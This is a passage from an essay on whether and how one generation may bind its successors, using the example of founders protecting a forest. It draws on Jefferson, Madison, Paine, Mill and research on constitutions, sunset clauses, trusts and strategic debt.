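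The other critics make similar concessions. Rozendal allows that wise and capable people would, in unusual cases, have good reason to use the option, though he notes that a small group might also use it to end a future that was going well. Lukas Gloor, whom *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes, thinks the naive argument mostly misses the point. He still says that option value raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", partly because later people will know more and will still have some risks to reduce.

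Other critics dispute Brauner and Grosse-Holz's wider conclusion, arguing that perhaps no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for extreme suffering, and that the people most likely to spread through space are those whose values favour spreading. They also dispute Brauner and Grosse-Holz's rough estimate of whether future people would relieve more suffering in the universe than they caused. The estimate assumed a 20% chance that the universe already contains suffering that people could relieve, that people would then spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on relieving it, and that altruistic spending would exceed deliberately harmful spending by 40 to 1. On these assumptions, about 5% of altruistic resources would go to relieving suffering, while spending to create suffering would equal 2.5% of those resources.

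The critics think the ratio would be 10 to 1 at best, which gives 4.5% and 10% and reverses the result. There is little evidence for either ratio. The critics grant that preventing extinction is probably good if happiness counts about as much as suffering. They too oppose any attempt to cause extinction. They think it would be counterproductive even for people who want to reduce suffering, and uncooperative toward everyone with other values.

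The objection to option value seems right about successors who are indifferent or malicious, but sorting all successors into good and bad leaves out societies that do terrible harm and still contain people who could persuade them to stop. The British campaign against the slave trade, for example, arose in one of the largest slave-trading nations of its time. The option value of survival depends partly on how many bad futures would contain such people, which nobody knows. It also depends on whether the harm could still be stopped by the time people wanted to stop it.

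One commenter on the post raises a different doubt, that keeping options open works best when you will use them yourself. Even after long reflection, humanity might choose the opposite of what the commenter would. The naturalists could say the same about the legislature. If they want this forest to stand whatever anyone else concludes, they would still lose if the legislature made a wise and well-informed decision to fell it.

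### When reversibility remains a strength

This doesn't justify making every commitment permanent. A lapse in a rule about museum tickets, or about a pine plantation that foresters can regrow in forty years, does harm that people can later repair. An unrepealable rule would prevent that modest harm but leave later people stuck with any mistake in the rule.

Removing a hazard can also do more harm than the hazard itself. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a world government that would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but is authoritarian enough to make the future 5% less valuable. If a good future counts as 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. The founders would face the same comparison if they could protect the forest forever only by giving a permanent authority the power to overrule every legislature.

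The value of openness also depends on what the founders doubt. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that survival has more option value for people who are unsure what is right than for people who are unsure whether anyone will care. Founders who suspect they have misjudged the forest's importance can expect help from successors who study the question honestly, but those who are sure of its importance and fear only indifference can expect very little.

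MacAskill has proposed the name "viatopia" for a society in which successors might use their options well. *Why viatopia is important* quotes him as saying that many moral points of view could flourish there, many possible futures would still be open, and people would think carefully before making major decisions. Critics of option value could fairly reply that such a society is also the least likely to cut down the forest thoughtlessly. But it might well correct a mistake that the founders made with the best intentions.

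That correction depends on whether later generations share the founders' blind spots. Suppose the founders drove people out of the forest to make a wilderness, and each later generation has an 80% chance of seeing that this was wrong. If the generations judge independently, the chance that at least one of the next three sees it is 1 − 0.2³, or more than 99%. If they all take their view from the same source, the chance stays at 80%. Independent judgement makes a wrongful law easier to correct, but it also raises the chance that some generation will fell a forest that ought to stand. If every generation learns from its schoolbooks that the forest was always empty, the wrong may go unnoticed for a very long time.

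## Whether one generation may bind the next

By the break-even rule, the founders may expect a better outcome if they bind their successors to keep the forest. They might also expect a better outcome from running their neighbours' lives, but few people would think that gave them the right to do it. Even a law that was certain to hold would need to be justified to the people living under it.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

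In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, wrote to his friend James Madison to ask whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought nobody in Europe or America had ever raised the question (*Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*). As Sloan (1993) points out in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, he was exaggerating, since much of the letter was commonplace at the time.

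Jefferson took it as self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take what it produces but may not use it up. When a man dies, Jefferson argued, his land returns to society, and the next owner holds it under its laws, not by the dead man's natural right. If a man could charge his debts to the land after his death, he could spend several generations' income from it in his own lifetime. Jefferson thought a whole generation had no more right to do this than any of its members.

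Thomas Jefferson wanted to find out how long a generation can commit itself, so he first imagined one whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could take on debts for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he turned to a table of deaths by the French naturalist Buffon. He calculated that half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that no nation can validly take on a debt for longer.

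In one of Jefferson's examples, the French borrow money from Genoa, pay nothing for 19 years, and then pay 12⅝% of the loan every year forever. Lenders would want that rate if the usual rate was 5%, because 100 livres at 5% compound interest grow to about 253 in 19 years, and 5% of 253 is about 12⅝. The borrowers would have "eaten, drank, and squandered" the money and left the whole bill to the next generation. Jefferson thought that generation would owe nothing.

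Jefferson set the same 19-year limit for constitutions and laws. Enforcing one for longer, he wrote, "is an act of force, and not of right". He denied that the power to repeal a law leaves later people as free as they would be if it expired. Voters are unequally represented, factions take over assemblies, and bribery corrupts them, so a majority may be unable to repeal a law it no longer wants.

Jefferson's reasoning matters more than his figure of 19 years, which depends on how long adults live. If adult life lasts sixty years, half of today's adults will die within thirty, so his method gives a limit of thirty years. His limit also does little for people who come of age soon after a vote. On his figures, more than a quarter of adults would have come of age within ten years of the vote, and the law would still bind them for another nine.

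Usufruct also limits what the successors may do. According to Monticello's *Generational Debt*, a page from the museum at Jefferson's home, the living have a right only to what they can fairly use in their own lifetimes. Someone with the usufruct of an orchard may eat the apples but may not sell the trees for firewood. On that reading, the successors can't clear the forest, even though the founders can't tie it up for ever. But Jefferson also wrote that the living may manage the earth as they please, and he didn't explain what should happen if they choose to use it up.

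### Madison's reply

Madison replied politely in February 1790 but didn't agree with much of Jefferson's argument. *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* distinguishes between constitutions, ordinary laws, and laws containing promises that a legislature can't revoke at will, such as public debts.

If a constitution expired on a fixed date, the country might have no government until people agreed on a new one. Frequent revision would also encourage factions and deprive the constitution of the respect that comes with age. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so if those laws expired too, property would lose value as the date approached, and people would have less reason to work steadily.

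Jefferson had argued that obstacles can stop a majority from repealing a bad law. Madison also pointed out that the same obstacles can stop it from renewing a good one. Suppose a small committee can block any bill about the forest. If the naturalists control the committee, a permanent law may outlast its public support, but if the sawyers control it, a law that must be renewed every 19 years may lapse while most people still want it.

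On debts, he argued that improvements made by the dead "form a charge against the living", who enjoy them. Driving off an invader protects later generations, so they can fairly help to pay for it, even after 19 years. But he held that the costs people inherit should not exceed the benefits.

This condition works well for wars of defence, because nearly everyone is glad to have escaped conquest, whatever else they value, but it works badly for the forest. Suppose keeping the forest costs the successors 50 in lost timber. They gain from the founders' law if they value the forest at 100, but lose if they value it at 10. The founders can't know in advance which will happen, because their successors' values may drift. The founders also didn't plant the forest, and Madison conceded that the living may have a title to the earth in its natural state.

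Madison argued that old laws still bind people because those who live under them without objecting have, in effect, agreed to them. Without this tacit consent, he thought, even majority rule would collapse, since every new adult would have to accept it expressly before a vote could bind them. Still, he liked Jefferson's principle as "a salutary curb on the living generation" and hoped it would discourage people from putting unjust or unnecessary burdens on their successors.

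### Burke and Paine

Later in 1790 the British politician Edmund Burke attacked the French Revolution in *Reflections on the Revolution in France*. He described the state as a partnership among the living, the dead and the unborn, because its purposes take many generations to achieve. He argued that no generation may dissolve it at will, as if it were a business trading in pepper and coffee. He also defended prescription, the rule that long possession gives an owner a good title, against a French assembly that was confiscating the estates of the Church and the nobility.

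The idea of a partnership between generations suits an old forest, which takes centuries to grow and which no single generation can replace. But partners normally share a purpose. If the successors no longer care about old forests, the founders can't appeal to a shared purpose to hold them to the partnership.

Thomas Paine replied to Burke in *The Rights of Man* (1791). Burke had relied on the English Parliament's promise in 1688 that the people and their descendants would submit to William and Mary and their heirs for ever. Paine accepted that this Parliament could act for the people who had chosen it, but argued that it had no power over people who did not yet exist, because nobody can own another person and no generation can own the ones that follow. He called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of tyrannies. He also pointed out that people in one age may think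 wrong what an earlier age thought right, and he wanted the living to decide such cases.

Unlike Jefferson, Paine didn't want laws to expire. He thought an old law keeps its force because the living could repeal it and haven't, which amounts to consent. This argument doesn't apply to a law that nobody can repeal, because silence is a sign of consent only from people who were able to object. The harder founders make it to repeal a law, the less its survival shows that later people accept it. A law that takes 51 votes out of 100 to repeal can survive with at most 50 members against it, but one that takes 90 can survive with 89 against it.

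Paine weighs the rights of the living against the authority of the dead, but he leaves out the people born after the living decide. If each generation should be as free as the ones before it, a later generation has no more right to fell a forest than the founders have to pass an unrepealable law, since both acts limit what the people after them can choose.

### How long a donor's wishes should last

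In *Corporation and Church Property*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill (1833) took a position between these two. He was writing about endowments, money or land that a donor sets aside for a public purpose such as a school or hospital. He argued that a donor's instructions should hold during the donor's life and afterwards only for as long as a prudent person could foresee.

English law already limited how long a landowner could control who inherited his estate. Mill found it absurd to think that a man can't know how best to divide his property among his descendants thirty years ahead, but can know how children should be educated five hundred years ahead. He thought pensioners already living on an endowment should keep their pensions for life. Since "there is no fear of robbing a dead man", he thought the state could redirect the money after they died.

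He added that no reasonable person who gave money to help the community would want to keep using one method after someone had found a better one. The founders who mainly want to treat nature well would agree, but for those who want to preserve this particular forest, no other use of the land could be a better method.

By 1869 Mill was defending donors against reformers who wanted a public body to control every charitable gift. In an article in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume V*, he proposed that the state should leave an endowment alone for perhaps fifty or a hundred years and then be free to change its purpose. He wanted to protect ideas that most people find odd. One man had left money for an animal hospital, and the newspapers were laughing at him. Mill thought the hospital would be very useful, and that a majority would never have paid for it. (It opened in London two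 years later.)

The Spectator's *Mr Mill on Endowments* agreed that unusual schemes deserve a trial but argued that thirty or forty years was plenty, since many schemes are silly from the start and long protection would keep those going too.

Both sides treated an endowment as an experiment whose results people can judge fairly soon. That suits the naturalists if they buy the forest with their own money, because a century would give them time to win other people over, but it doesn't suit what happens when the century ends. If the state turns a hospital fund into a school fund, a later government can turn it back, but it can't restore felled trees. Mill saw a similar danger with money. He insisted that any new purpose also be permanent, so that a government short of cash wouldn't be tempted to spend the endowment.

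Elsewhere in the same volume, Mill gave only limited support to prescription. He accepted that there are good practical reasons to leave very old wrongs alone, for instance when the evidence has gone or when undoing them would cause more upheaval. But he thought that a wrong gets worse the longer it lasts, and that treating it as acceptable because of its age goes against most people's sense of justice. If the founders had driven people out of the forest to make a wilderness, the law's age would be a poor defence of it.

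### Ulysses and his crew

Another defence of binding compares it to self-control. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs them to let him go. The political theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard model of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and some writers have similarly defended constitutions as a way for a society that knows it may panic to protect itself in advance.

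*Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) explains why Ulysses remains his own master. He is clear-headed when he gives the order and will be out of his mind when he wants to cancel it. The crew make no decisions of their own, because he has told them exactly what to do.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron denies that constitutions are like this. As Kis reports, Waldron thinks a compulsory delay would be enough to deal with panics, because they pass quickly. Most conflicts between an earlier majority and a later one are good-faith disagreements between sane people, and there is no reason to treat the earlier view as society's real opinion and the later one as madness. Judges who apply a constitution are also unlike the crew, because they have to interpret abstract principles for themselves. Waldron's *Law and Disagreement* adds that judges disagree about rights along the same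 lines as everybody else.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) came to accept part of a criticism by the historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that politicians only ever try to bind other people. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He notes that Ulysses constrained his rowers as well as himself, by putting wax in their ears.

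An older case is no more reassuring. The second chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* cites Spinoza, who used the kings of Persia as an example of rulers who could not repeal their own laws. His source was the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel, in which officials persuade the king to forbid prayer to anyone but himself for thirty days. When Daniel breaks the decree, the king regrets it but cannot repeal it. He must throw Daniel to the lions, and Daniel survives only because an angel protects him.

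Kis has a good reply to Waldron. Members of parliament, like judges, are a tiny minority of the people and use their own judgement. If those facts make judicial review undemocratic, they seem to make parliaments undemocratic too, and Waldron supports parliaments. Kis suggests that sensible people might choose to limit themselves, because some procedures lead to correct decisions more often than others.

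The legal theorist Stephen Holmes offered a different defence in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), which asks how government by consent can allow a constitutional convention to pre-empt the consent of later people. His answer, in Kis's summary, is that individuals can't decide anything together until they have settled how to decide, and they can't reopen that question at every vote. Founders who fix the rules for elections therefore enable their successors to make collective decisions they otherwise couldn't make.

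These arguments give the founders little support for their forest law. Holmes's defence covers rules for making decisions, but the forest law forbids one particular decision. The comparison with Ulysses would justify some protection against a rush for timber after a great fire, because people might well regret the felling a few years later. But Ulysses will be grateful for being tied up once the ship has passed the island, whereas people who have stopped caring about old forests are as lucid as the founders were and may never be grateful for the law.

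### Protecting other people's power to choose

Binding successors is much easier to justify when it stops them from doing something to other people. A majority that permanently abolished elections would take the right to self-government away from everyone who came later, even if it claimed to be exercising that right itself. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's freedom does not include the freedom to sell himself into slavery. A generation's right to govern itself seems even less likely to include a right to end self-government for others.

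Waldron's own work gives some support to this exception. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, Waldron holds that democracy requires that individuals have the right to take part in making the laws. He also objects that constitutional rights do not become democratic just because people voted for them, since people can vote for undemocratic things. In *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, González-Ricoy (2013) defends precommitment against this objection. But the objection also applies to a majority that votes to end voting.

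Slavery is a similar case. Paine rejected the rule of the dead because nobody can own another person, so a generation that wanted to restore slavery could hardly use his argument to get rid of an old ban. It would owe obedience to the ban because of the people it meant to enslave, who would be alive and could speak for themselves, regardless of what the founders wanted. In the same way, the Gambia's ban on female genital cutting stops parents from making a permanent choice for a girl that she could make for herself as an adult. As Kis argues, people whose society systematically discriminates against them are not partners in its self-government, and the rest of the society simply rules them.

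The exception is roughly that one generation may stop the next from taking away other people's power to make the choices that it claims for itself. Since the rule exists for the sake of those other people, those who can waive it should be allowed to. If the law protects the homes of people who live in the forest, for example, they may agree to let the loggers in.

The exception helps the founders less than they might hope. Felling the whole forest would take a choice away from the third generation, but a permanent ban on felling would take it away from both the second and the third. A rule based on usufruct would be fairer to all of them. If a tree takes 500 years to grow old and a generation lasts 25 years, each generation could fell a twentieth of the forest and let it grow back. But after twenty generations, only about a twentieth of the forest would be as old as the whole forest was at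 the start, so the naturalists would consider most of it lost.

### Whether the exception takes sides

The founders want to state the exception without assuming that their own values are right. They can come close when the exception protects people, because they need only ask their successors to apply their own principle to everyone. Successors who claim the right to govern themselves simply because they are living adults can't consistently deny it to other living adults, or to the adults of the next century.

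Consistency alone cannot settle who has rights, though. Slave owners often claimed liberty for themselves and denied that the people they enslaved were entitled to it. To answer them, the founders have to say that enslaved people count, a moral claim that the slave owners reject. Even people who agree that everyone counts will disagree about details, such as whether sixteen-year-olds or prisoners should vote, and somebody has to settle those disagreements.

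The difficulty is plainer with animals. A hen can't vote or waive a rule that protects it, and it doesn't claim a right to govern itself. It can suffer, but successors will see that as a reason for a permanent ban on factory farming only if they already think animal suffering matters. The founders may well be right that it does, but they would still be imposing a value their successors might not hold, and they ought to say so. Founders who want to protect trees for the trees' own sake have even less to appeal to, since a tree makes no choices and, as far as anyone knows, feels nothing.

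Protecting third parties is also an easy justification to abuse, because almost any campaign can claim to do it. Supporters of Prohibition wanted to protect women and children, and eugenicists said they were acting for future generations. The founders could test their exception by imagining how people they disagree with would use it. Suppose devout founders had outlawed heresy for ever in order to save children's souls. Their law fails the test because it takes away a choice that a heretic's children would otherwise have had, to return to the old faith. Prohibition mostly fails too, because a ban on alcohol also stops people who would have harmed nobody, whereas a law against beating one's wife protects her directly.

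The devout founders would not accept this result, because they think salvation matters more than choice, and the exception rests on the opposite view. So the exception is not neutral, although it assumes much less than a law that fixes one view of forests or of God.

Leaving everything to majority vote isn't neutral either. Estlund, in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, reads Waldron as saying that political justification can't go beyond fair majority procedures, because anything more substantive fails to respect reasonable disagreement. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, denies both that disagreement alone obliges a democratic government to be neutral and that majority voting is desirable because it is neutral. If 51 of 100 legislators vote to fell a forest, the other 49 lose it completely, and so does everyone born later.

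Since no rule is neutral, it makes more sense to ask how much harm each would do if the founders were wrong. If they entrench free elections and people later think another system is better, those people will be stuck with voting, but they can still vote for almost anything else they want. If the founders entrench protection of the wilderness and were wrong to drive out the people who lived there, every later generation of those people will lose its home.

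## Choosing how firmly to bind successors

Founders who conclude that they may bind their successors still have to choose a method. *Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) describes two basic methods. People can remove an option, as Hernán Cortés did when he sank his ships so that his men could not retreat from Mexico, or they can leave the option open but make it less attractive. Laws mostly work in the second way, because a rule isn't a physical obstacle and people can ignore it if enough of them agree to.

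Firm commitments are also hard to make, for the same reason they are hard to undo. If changing the constitution takes 67 of 100 votes, the founders can add the forest law with their 75 seats. If it takes 80, their successors would find the law very hard to remove, but the founders don't have enough votes to add it.

### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Opponents can therefore end the law by blocking its renewal, without having to pass a repeal. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. In 2004 the Senate voted to attach a ten-year extension to another bill but then rejected that bill, and the ban lapsed, although polls suggested that most Americans wanted to keep it.

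The case for expiry dates is that old laws stop fitting the world, which Callander and Martin (2024), in *Policy Decay and Political Competition*, call policy decay. A forest law might list a beetle that has died out and omit one that has since arrived, and an expiry date forces the legislature to review the law. But Callander and Martin also argue that when a law needs action, the majority party can use its control over proposals to win changes beyond those needed to fix it, while the minority can obstruct.

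At each renewal, then, the sawyers might demand part of the forest in exchange for their agreement. If they took 5% of the remaining trees every twenty years, 77% of the forest would be left after a century and 28% after five centuries. Early signs of this kind of failure are one-year renewals and renewals that legislators attach to unrelated bills in the last week before the deadline.

Temporary terms work better when everyone would rather have some agreement than none. Forethought gives the example of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started in 1964 with interim agreements, under which an American company held about 61% of the shares. After five years they began negotiating definitive agreements, which came into force four years later. The temporary terms helped to bring in other countries, which might have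 refused such a large degree of American control if it had been permanent.

The interim agreements stayed in force until the definitive ones replaced them, so the satellites were never without an owner. The founders could copy this by setting a date by which the legislature must review the forest law, and keeping the old rules in force until it agrees on new ones. Opponents could then no longer end the law just by blocking a vote.

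### Notice periods and second votes

A legislature can also make repeal slow. In Norway, members of parliament must propose a constitutional amendment before an election and vote on it afterward. They have still passed 316 amendments since 1814, in 67 different years, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014).

Greece uses delay to keep parties from rewriting the voting system for their own benefit. Tsebelis (2021) explains in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* that a new electoral law applies at the next election only if two thirds of parliament supports it, and otherwise applies from the one after. France leaves its voting system to ordinary law, and its politicians switched to proportional representation in 1985 and back in 1986.

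The protection a delay gives the forest depends on how long majorities last. Suppose each legislature sits for four years and has a 10% chance of containing a majority for felling. The table shows the chance that the law survives a century, or 25 legislatures. In the second row, a majority for felling has a 70% chance of lasting through the next election.

| | One vote is enough to repeal | Repeal takes votes in two successive legislatures |
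|---|---|---|
| Majorities come and go at random | 7% | 80% |
| A majority for felling usually lasts | 40% | 54% |

A second vote protects very well against a passing mood but much less well against a lasting change in opinion. It therefore suits founders who fear panic, or a faction winning one vote by luck, better than those who fear value drift.

Delay has other weaknesses. Loggers may start cutting early if they expect the second vote to go their way. If the notice period is itself an ordinary law, a simple majority can abolish it and then immediately repeal the laws it protected, so a bill to shorten the wait is usually the first sign of an attempt at repeal. The landmine treaty's rule against leaving in wartime also gave governments that feared a war a reason to leave before it began.

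### Supermajorities and clauses that nobody may amend

A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, often two thirds of the votes. If support for a law falls steadily, such a rule delays repeal by a predictable amount of time. Suppose 60% of legislators support the forest law today and support falls by half a percentage point a year. A simple majority could repeal it after about twenty years. The law would last about 53 years if repeal took two thirds of the votes, and a century if it took 90%.

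A very high bar can also backfire. In a model by Messner and Polborn (2012), voters know what an irreversible project would bring them now, but not what it would bring them later. They can approve it at once or wait, learn more and vote again. For example, a voter might gain 2 from felling the forest now and, with equal probability, gain or lose 6 in the next period.

Felling now is worth 2 to this voter on average. If the later vote always matches what the voter wants, waiting is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the voter waits. But if a high bar would block felling half the time when the voter turns out to want it, waiting is worth only 1.5, and the voter supports felling now. If enough others reason this way, a rule meant to protect the forest could lead to it being felled sooner.

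Some constitutions go further and forbid certain amendments. Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law protects human dignity and the federal system in this way. Sánchez-Cuenca points out that a parliament could first amend Article 79 and then amend the provisions it had protected, though many German lawyers would dispute that this is legal. More importantly, a constitution can lose its force if enough people stop accepting it as binding.

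People also get around such a rule without changing its text. In the biblical Book of Esther, quoted in *Commitment Problems in Government* (Glazer, 2021), the Persian king can't withdraw an edict ordering the murder of the Jews, so he issues a second edict that lets them arm and defend themselves. A legislature that could not repeal the forest law might redefine "old forest" to mean trees over a thousand years old, or stop paying the wardens. The founders' allies should watch definitions and budgets at least as closely as the clause itself.

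### How long constitutions last

The best evidence on firm rules comes from national constitutions. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) recorded every major constitutional change in every independent state from 1789 to 2006. Of the 792 constitutions they counted, countries had replaced 518 and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years, the limit Jefferson proposed.

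If half of constitutions fail within nineteen years, that is equivalent to a constant failure rate of about 3.6% a year. At that rate, roughly one constitution in forty would last a century. So a clause in a typical constitution isn't obviously safer than an ordinary law with a 1% yearly chance of repeal. The founders should look at their own country's record, since the Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions by 2006, while the United States was still using one more than two hundred years old.

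Elkins and colleagues explain these deaths mainly by crises and ambitious leaders. When a leader wants to do something the constitution forbids, they can obey it, amend it, get a court to reinterpret it, or replace it. War and economic collapse make it harder to obey. If other politicians and the public will enforce the constitution, and amending it is fairly easy, a leader is more likely to change a few clauses than to replace the whole document. In the data, constitutions with flexible amendment procedures did tend to last longer, as did those that more people took part in adopting.

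This may not help the founders, because they want a particular clause to survive, and an easy amendment procedure makes that clause easier to delete. Suppose a rigid constitution has a 4% chance of being replaced each year, and half of all replacements drop the forest clause. The clause then has a 2% chance of disappearing each year. Suppose a flexible constitution halves the risk of replacement but adds a 2% yearly chance that legislators will remove the clause by amendment. The constitution then lasts 50 years on average instead of 25, but the clause's yearly risk rises to 3%, and its average life falls from 50 years to 33.

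A clause can also carry over into the constitution that replaces its own. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, versus 0.98 for a constitution before and after a year of amendments. Chile still uses the constitution that Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship introduced in 1980, though later governments have amended it heavily.

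Researchers also disagree about whether formal amendment rules have much effect. Tsebelis reports that Ginsburg and Melton examined 790 constitutions in 2015 and found no significant link between the rules and how often countries amended their constitutions. How often a country had amended its previous constitution did predict amendments, and they took this as a measure of its "amendment culture".

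Tsebelis objects that this measure would hide the effect of the rules, and that many of the 790 constitutions belonged to dictatorships, where the text may not constrain anyone. He studied 94 democracies instead and gave more weight to important amendments. Stricter rules in these countries were associated with fewer significant amendments, while looser rules allowed change but didn't always lead to it. His study seems the better test for the founders, who care about one important clause in what they hope will remain a democracy.

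### Land in trust

The naturalists could take the forest out of ordinary politics by buying it and giving it to trustees. In England, the National Trust has been able since 1907 to declare its land inalienable, meaning the trust can't sell it. A government can take such land against the trust's wishes only through a special procedure in Parliament. For other charities, a court can usually approve a new purpose if the old one has become impossible or useless.

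A trust protects the forest from voters but makes it depend on the trustees. In Sánchez-Cuenca's general account of this problem, the more independence people give an agent, the more believable their commitment becomes, but the more easily the agent can use that independence against them.

Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, found signs of this in American charitable foundations. Galle used donor data and a large archive of tax returns to examine what changed when a foundation's last living donor died. The ratio of administrative costs to grants rose by about 12%, for example from 10 cents per dollar of grants to 11.2 cents. The share of assets that foundations spent each year fell by about 7%.

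Donors die at more or less random times, so Galle attributes the change to the loss of their supervision. On this reading, managers run the foundation more for their own comfort and security once no donor is watching them. Part of the rise in the ratio may reflect the fall in grants. If grants fell by 7% and assets stayed the same, administrative costs would need to rise by only about 4% to produce the rise. Some donors probably also did unpaid work that the foundation then had to hire someone to do.

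The changes are modest and concern spending, so they don't show that the foundations abandoned their donors' causes. But they appeared as soon as the donor died, when hardly any managers could have had time to change their values. A trust meant to last for centuries would have to survive this kind of self-interest as well as value drift. Galle recommends keeping or raising the minimum that foundations must pay out each year. Payments would be a poor measure of a forest trust's success, and it would make more sense to have outside surveyors count the trees.

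### Projects that outlast a government

Governments can also bind their successors by building things. The economist Amihai Glazer analysed this in *Politics and the choice of durability* (1989). According to the summary in Glazer and Proost's *Capital-Intensive Projects Induce More Effort Than Labor-Intensive Projects* (2008), he found that a government unsure whether later governments will support a programme will favour durable projects.

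An invented example with two periods shows the effect. The founders govern in the first period and their successors in the second. The founders value protecting the forest from fire at 50 in each period, and there are two ways to do it:

- Wardens cost 30 per period, and each government decides whether to hire them.
- A network of ponds and firebreaks costs 70 now and works for both periods.

If the founders were sure that their successors would hire wardens, they would choose wardens too. These bring a net 20 in each period, or 40 in all, while the ponds bring 100 − 70 = 30. But let *r* be the chance that the successors will keep the wardens on. The wardens are then worth

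20 + 20*r*

and the ponds are still worth 30. The founders should build the ponds if *r* is less than one half, although the same protection would cost 10 less with wardens.

If the successors value fire protection at only 10, they wouldn't pay 30 for wardens, but they would still use ponds that someone else had paid for. If the founders borrowed the 70 and left them half the debt, the successors would pay 35 for something worth 10 to them.

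Choosing a durable option also means giving up the chance to respond to new facts. Suppose there is a 20% chance that beetles will kill the forest before the second period. The ponds are now worth 50 + 0.8 × 50 − 70 = 20. The wardens are worth 20 + 0.8 × 20*r*, since nobody would hire them if the forest were dead. The wardens are now the better choice if there is any chance that the successors will keep them.

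The evidence for Glazer's effect is mixed. In *Legislative Turnover, Fiscal Policy, and Economic Growth*, Uppal and Glazer (2015) used term limits and the redrawing of electoral districts to study what happens when American state legislators lose their seats more often. Higher turnover raised capital spending, such as spending on roads and buildings. Glazer's lecture slides report an increase of 0.2 percentage points for a 25-point rise in turnover, compared with average capital spending of about 1% of a state's income. New legislators may spend more on capital projects to bind their successors, but they may also do it because they like opening new public works.

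An earlier study by Crain and Oakley, which Glazer also cites, found more public capital in states with volatile electorates, as the theory predicts. It also found about $40 more per person in states that let governors serve unlimited terms, although the theory predicts less there.

Glazer and Proost give another reason why a permanent design may be better. A city can change its bus routes at any time but has to fix a railway's route before building it. In their model, a mayor who can get a design right will do so for a railway if all the future benefits outweigh the effort. With buses, the mayor may leave the work to the next mayor, who may do the same. If a good design is worth 1 a year and the discount rate is 5%, a mayor will make an effort worth up to 21 for a railway, but may put off the work for buses once the effort exceeds 1. A forest law that everyone expects to revise in twenty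 years could be designed with too little care for the same reason.

Most projects also need money after they are built. Howell, Krasa and Polborn (2020), in *Political Conflict over Time*, assume that a programme's launch is irreversible, because later governments inherit its equipment and expertise, but that each government chooses how much to spend on running it, and may spend nothing. A hostile government might leave the founders' ponds to silt up, and an unrepaired pump would be an early warning of this. A friendly government could later restore the ponds for less than the original cost, so durable projects may help most when opinion goes back and forth.

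### Leaving debts or savings

A government can restrict its successors by leaving them short of money. In *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, Persson and Svensson (1989) imagine a conservative government that wants low public spending and knows that its successor will want more. The conservatives can cut taxes and borrow. The next government has to repay the debt, so it spends less than it would like, though still more than the conservatives would have.

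When conservatives borrow to limit a successor's spending, they also harm the economy, because taxes do less harm when they stay fairly steady, and borrowing makes them too low now and too high later. Only a "stubborn" conservative government, one that cares more about the level of spending than about this harm, will borrow more than it would if it were sure to stay in power. A government that wants high spending has the opposite incentive, to pay off debt so that its thrifty successor has more room to spend.

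Swedish local governments seem to behave like this. Pettersson Lidbom (1997), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, studied 277 municipalities over seven elections between 1976 and 1994. The study estimated a government's chance of losing from how often power had changed hands in its municipality. A right-wing government certain of defeat left 15% more debt than one certain of staying in office, and a left-wing government certain of defeat left 11% less.

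These results count against a rival theory in which both sides borrow more when they expect to lose. They depend on comparing safe municipalities, 42% of which never changed hands, with contested ones. The two groups may differ in other ways that affect debt, though a statistical test found no sign of this.

Debt would be a bad way for the founders to protect the forest. Indebted successors might have less money for logging roads, but they would have a strong reason to sell the timber. The founders should instead leave their successors rich enough not to need the income from timber.

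### People with something to lose

A policy may last because it has created a group who would suffer if it ended. *The Political Economy of Commitment to Policies* (Delfgaauw and Swank, 2023) gives the example of Dutch tax relief on mortgage interest, introduced to encourage people to buy homes. Once most households owned their homes, politicians thought it politically suicidal even to discuss abolishing the relief, although it badly distorted the housing market. Dutch governments have reduced it since 2013, but only gradually.

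In one model, a government promises a subsidy to people who make an investment, and voters can change the subsidy afterwards. If most voters have invested, they will protect the subsidy themselves, so the government doesn't need a special way to bind itself. If only a minority has invested, the majority will be tempted to cut the payments, and the government tends either to bind itself very tightly or to give up on the policy. Germany bound itself tightly in 2000, when it guaranteed renewable energy investors a price for twenty years. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it in 2014.

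The founders could therefore pay every household a yearly share of the forest's income from visitors. That would work better than a large payment to a few hoteliers, whom other voters could easily outvote. But people would defend the payment and not necessarily the trees. After the new dam drew visitors away, the payments would shrink and so would support for the law. Residents might also campaign for a cable car or a ski run to increase their income, which would suggest that they had begun to put money ahead of protecting the forest.

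Some politicians gain from keeping a policy insecure. In the model by Howell and colleagues, a party that likes a project may postpone it to keep an electoral advantage. For example, a naturalist party that wins votes by promising to save the forest might win fewer once everybody believes the forest is safe.

### A store that closes in stages

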